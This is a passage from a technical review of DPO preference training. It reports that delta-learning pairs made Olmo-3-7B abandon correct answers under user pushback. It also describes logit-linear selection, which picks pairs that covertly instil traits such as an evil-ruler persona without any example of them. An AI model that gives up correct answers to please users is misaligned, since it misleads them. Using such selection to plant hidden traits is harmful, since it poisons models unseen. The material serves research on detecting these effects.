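Pan et al. and Geng et al. trained the same starting model, so its strength can't explain their different conclusions. The studies differed in how good the chosen responses were relative to that model. SFT on the best responses in Pan et al. nearly tripled the model's AlpacaEval 2 score, so it could learn a lot by imitating them. Responses from the small Qwen models were less useful as examples, and contrast accounted for more of the gain. Contrast also matters more when the starting model is stronger. Olmo 3 no longer benefited from imitating a 32B model but could still learn from how that model's responses differed from those of a much weaker one.

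Both effects also level off, so neither will show up in a study that tests only the range where it has already done so. Even the narrowest gap in the fixed-chosen experiment may have been wide enough for DPO to learn from, which would make the rejected response look unimportant. In the Qwen pairings, most chosen models were at least as strong as the model in training, so their quality appeared to matter little. The two studies measured quality on different scales, so their ranges can't be compared directly. The clearest failures, with 72B-over-14B pairs and with students' own near misses, occurred when the rejected response was too good.

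The result also depends on the benchmark. In the study by Pan and colleagues, at a gap of about 3.5, raising the quality of the chosen responses added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.7 on GSM8K. Geng and colleagues base their main claim on an average of 11 benchmarks, where a gain of 8.7 points on one benchmark adds only 0.8. AlpacaEval 2 may also reward a style that a model can learn by imitation. But its scores don't simply track the quality of the chosen responses, since training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs gave a higher score than training on the official Tülu 3 data.

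The evidence supports using the best chosen responses available and pairing them with responses that are clearly worse but still attempt the task. As models improve, it becomes harder to find responses better than their own, but weaker models can still easily supply worse ones. However, the two models that generate the responses also differ in ways that nobody intended to teach, and DPO can amplify those differences too, including a tendency towards sycophancy.

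## Can preference pairs teach behaviour that none of them shows?

If DPO amplifies whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, it should also amplify traits that nobody labelled. The risk is greatest in delta learning, where one model writes every chosen response and a weaker model writes every rejected one, so any difference between the two models' habits also separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on sycophantic agreement, the tendency to abandon a correct answer because the user objects.

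### Giving up correct answers

In the test, a model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, and the user then challenges the answer without suggesting another. Some challenges are mild ("Are you sure?"), while others order the model to correct itself. Blank and colleagues used 11 challenges on each of 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly. The sycophancy rate is the share of these correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones, averaged over the challenges.

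Olmo-3-7B's rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. Almost half of its 260,000 preference pairs came from delta learning, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 selected the chosen and rejected responses from the outputs of 23 open models. DPO gave a rate of 38.1% when trained on the delta-learning pairs alone and 21.1% on the judged pairs alone.

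Qwen3-32B, which generated the chosen responses, had a sycophancy rate of only 13.6%, and Qwen3-0.6B, which generated the rejected ones, had a rate of 0.6%. The trained model therefore became almost three times as sycophantic as Qwen3-32B. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses became the chosen ones, the trained model's rate fell to 0.6%. Geng and colleagues also saw a model overshoot its chosen responses. After training on pairs that preferred three sections to two, it wrote 81.

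### Does the generators' sycophancy predict the student's?

Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with other pairs of generators from the Qwen3, OLMo-2 and Llama 3 families, training 15 new models. As a predictor, they used

$$\ln\frac{s_c}{s_r}.$$

Here $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the chosen and rejected generators' own sycophancy rates. This choice follows from the density-ratio formula for DPO's optimum. Across the trained models, the predictor explained 76% of the variation in sycophancy ($R^2 = 0.76$). The table shows some of the pairings, all starting from the SFT model, which had a sycophancy rate of 12.5%.

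| Chosen generator (rate) | Rejected generator (rate) | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
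| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |

The generators' size might explain these results just as well as their sycophancy. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet choosing its responses over the smaller model's nearly doubled the student's sycophancy rate, and the reverse pairing halved it. The OLMo-2 pairs favour the sycophancy explanation, because the smaller OLMo-2 model is more sycophantic and choosing its responses raised the student's rate.

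The correlation also depends heavily on one generator. The published rates cover 16 pairings, including the original, and six of them involve Qwen3-0.6B. Without those six, the sycophancy ratio's $R^2$ drops to about 0.2, while the ratio of the generators' parameter counts still gives about 0.5. Neither figure is precise, because there are few pairings and many share a generator. Swapping the labels clearly shows that the student's behaviour depends on which generator supplies the chosen responses, but the generators' own sycophancy rates may not be the cause. The student could be learning a broader difference between strong and weak models that includes a readiness to change its answers.

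### How general is the behaviour?

Blank and colleagues also tried six challenges in which the user proposes a specific wrong option. Olmo-3-7B gave in to these 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO, so DPO had no visible effect. The student trained with swapped labels almost never changed its answer in the main test but gave in to these challenges 81.7% of the time, so it isn't generally resistant to pressure. It may repeat its answer unless the user offers a different one.

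The researchers argue that this doesn't affect their conclusions because the models' ranking stays mostly the same. But the ranking reverses for the two models that generated Olmo's data. Qwen3-0.6B gave in to the specific suggestions 59.1% of the time, compared with 54.0% for Qwen3-32B. DPO may have transferred a willingness to revise an answer on request. This is harmful when the answer was right, but it overlaps with following instructions.

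A second starting model shows the same limit. Tülu-3-8B's rate in the main test fell from 11.4% to 7.0% after DPO on pairs that an AI judge had picked from the outputs of many models. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B to write the responses, the rate rose to 27.0%. They used Olmo 3's training settings, so the two runs may differ in more than the generators. When the user proposed a wrong option, however, the two trained models accepted it about equally often, 61.2% of the time with the judged pairs and 59.7% with the new ones.

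Judged pairs probably transfer less because they mix responses from many models, so any one model's habits appear less consistently across the dataset. They still raised Olmo's rate, perhaps because the judge tended to prefer the responses of larger models. A judge can also pass on its own preferences, as in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), where a student model picked up a judge model's preference for an animal from the judge's choices between number sequences.

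### Contrast or imitation?

Blank and colleagues trained the same Olmo model with six other objectives that use both good and bad responses, including SimPO. All six produced rates between 32.4% and 44.5%, at least as high as the official DPO model's. The highest figure is doubtful because nearly half of that model's second answers contained no readable choice.

SFT on the chosen responses raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Most of the effect therefore seems to require the contrast with the rejected responses, but imitation contributes too. Even SFT took the student well past Qwen3-32B's own 13.6%, so it did more than copy how often that model changes its answers.

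The student might still have learned sycophancy from examples of it in the data. To check, the researchers searched the multi-turn conversations, which make up 4% of the dataset, for users correcting the model. Only 11 pairs involved a factual correction. In those, the user usually asked for something the model had missed, and both responses complied.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) offers a subtler explanation. Preference data that reward agreement with the user's opinion could teach a model the general rule that agreement is good, which training would then amplify. Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 score both responses in every pair for agreement with the user, without telling it which was chosen. About 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed. When the user was wrong and only one response agreed, that response was chosen 10.6%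 of the time. On this measure the data discourage sycophancy, so a simple preference for agreement can't explain why sycophancy increased.

### How small differences add up

A pair can carry information about a trait without containing an example of it. Suppose each pair has a 51% chance of pushing the model one step towards a trait and a 49% chance of pushing it one step away. Someone reading a single pair would learn almost nothing about the trait. But over 125,000 pairs, the expected net push is 2,500 steps towards it, and random variation typically changes that by only about 350 steps.

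Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, developed a way to find such pushes, called logit-linear selection (LLS). They describe the target trait with a system prompt $s$, an instruction placed before the conversation, and score each pair by how much this instruction strengthens a model's preference for the chosen response:

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x, s)}{\pi(y_r \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)}.$$

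If the instruction raises the chosen response's log-probability by 0.3 and the rejected response's by 0.1, the score is 0.2. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains a student model on them without the instruction.

The method relies on an approximate regularity in language models. The log-probability of a response under an instruction is close to an inner product between one vector for the instruction and another for the prompt and response:

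$$\log \pi(y \mid x, s) \approx \langle \phi(s),\, \psi(x,y) \rangle.$$

These vectors have around 10,000 dimensions, far fewer than the number of possible texts. Writing $\phi(\varnothing)$ for the vector with no instruction, the score becomes

$$w \approx \big\langle \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing),\; \psi(x,y_c) - \psi(x,y_r) \big\rangle.$$

The score measures how far the difference between the two responses points in the same direction as the instruction. A pair about tax law will usually have a small positive or negative score for an instruction to love owls. If training uses only pairs with positive scores, the component they share adds up, while their unrelated differences tend to cancel out.

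In the lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, Shetty (2026), one of the researchers, states a theorem to this effect. On the selected pairs, a student that nearly minimises the DPO loss changes its preferences in a way that correlates with the effect of the instruction. The proof assumes that the selecting model is close to the reference model and that training leaves the vectors $\psi$ fixed. Syla and Li (2026), in their notes on the lecture, also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, call the second assumption a working hypothesis. It resembles Ren and Sutherland's assumption that the relative influence of examples stays stable.

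In the experiments, OLMo2-7B-Instruct scored the pairs in Tulu 2.5, a general preference dataset, and the researchers trained student models on the top 10%. Some students mentioned an animal the researchers had picked when answering unrelated questions, although none of the selected pairs mentioned it. Others replied in a foreign language after training only on English text, or took on the persona of an evil ruler. The selected pairs also affected models other than the one that scored them.

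These results show that a hidden signal can add up, but they come from subsets selected to contain one. Nobody selected Olmo's data for sycophancy. The same accumulation could still occur, because all the delta-learning pairs come from the same two generators and may lean slightly in the same direction.

### Why filtering mostly fails

If a few pairs were responsible for Olmo's sycophancy, removing them should reduce it. Blank and colleagues filtered the data using probe-based data attribution, which computes how the model's internal activations on the test questions changed between SFT and DPO, then ranks the training pairs by how closely the difference between their two responses matches that change. In earlier work, removing the top 30,000 pairs had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%, but removing 60,000 pairs from Olmo's data barely affected sycophancy.

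Training on random subsets of the delta-learning pairs helps explain this:

| Delta-learning pairs used | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

Training on a random 75,000 pairs, less than 30% of the full dataset, was enough to match the official DPO model. Any filter that leaves this many delta-learning pairs will probably fail unless the pairs it removes contribute much more than average to what the model learns.

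LLS did not find such pairs either. The researchers used an instruction to yield to social pressure, which raised the SFT model's sycophancy rate from 22.6% to 38.6% on a separate set of questions. Students trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring delta-learning pairs were at most 3 percentage points more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random ones. There was no difference with Olmo's own training settings, although LLS did work on Tulu 2.5.

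Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across the whole delta-learning dataset, so no subset stands out. The instruction may also fail to capture what the student learned. An instruction to be "extremely sycophantic" and always agree with the user raised the rate by only 0.8 points, so this behaviour is evidently hard to describe in words. The results from random subsets are better evidence that the signal is diffuse, since they don't depend on any description of the trait.

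### A behaviour that improved only with DPO

Preference training can also remove a fault that SFT does not remove. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) studies goal displacement, in which a model offers comfort in place of the practical help the user asked for. For example, someone who has just lost their job and asks what to do first needs information about unemployment benefits as well as reassurance that they are not alone. Raters imagine deleting every purely supportive sentence from a response and judge whether a useful answer remains.

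Ariel and Laban tested OLMo-2 7B at three stages of training on 65 prompts that combined emotional distress with a hard practical constraint. Two AI judges found goal displacement in 52.3% of responses both before and after SFT, and in 13.8% after DPO. In a smaller check scored by humans, with 25 responses per stage drawn from all the benchmark's prompt types, the rate fell from 32% after SFT to 4% after DPO.

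DPO didn't make the model generally better at recognising what users wanted. On prompts where the user wanted only empathy, the model gave advice 31.4% of the time before DPO and 34.3% afterwards. The model may have learned to favour practical content whether or not the user asked for it.

This improvement needn't have come from a hidden signal, because many of the preference pairs may have directly favoured practical answers over vague ones. Ariel and Laban did not examine the pairs. They also did not train a model with SFT on the chosen responses, so the result doesn't show whether the model improved by contrasting chosen with rejected responses or by imitating the chosen ones. Still, it shows that looking only for harmful side effects would give a one-sided picture of what DPO changes.

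### Choosing generators and checking the data

Blank and colleagues recommend using generators with similar levels of sycophancy, in practice by letting a judge pick responses from a large pool of models. Matching the levels is not a reliable safeguard, since preferring Qwen3-14B's responses over Qwen3-4B's doubled the student's sycophancy rate even though the two generators' rates were close. The Tülu result gives more support to using a mixed pool, but mixing may weaken the consistent contrast that makes delta learning effective. The study measured sycophancy and MMLU accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of DPO's wider benefit would remain with a mixed pool.

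Diffuse signals are hard to find by reading the pairs or by asking a model to judge them one at a time. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that searches for a prompt describing what a set of preference pairs teaches as a whole. SALVE recovered prompts reflecting sycophancy and misalignment from pairs that LLS had selected for those traits. Ordinary delta-learning data would be a harder test, because nobody has concentrated the signal in advance.

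The most dependable check is to train a model on the data and test its behaviour before and after, including in situations that the pairs don't cover. Training a second model with the labels swapped can show whether a change depends on which generator's responses are labelled as chosen. These trial runs need to be large, because a small one could easily miss a problem that becomes serious at full scale. With 10,000 pairs, for example, Olmo's sycophancy rate rose by less than 2 percentage points, but the problem became serious with the full dataset.
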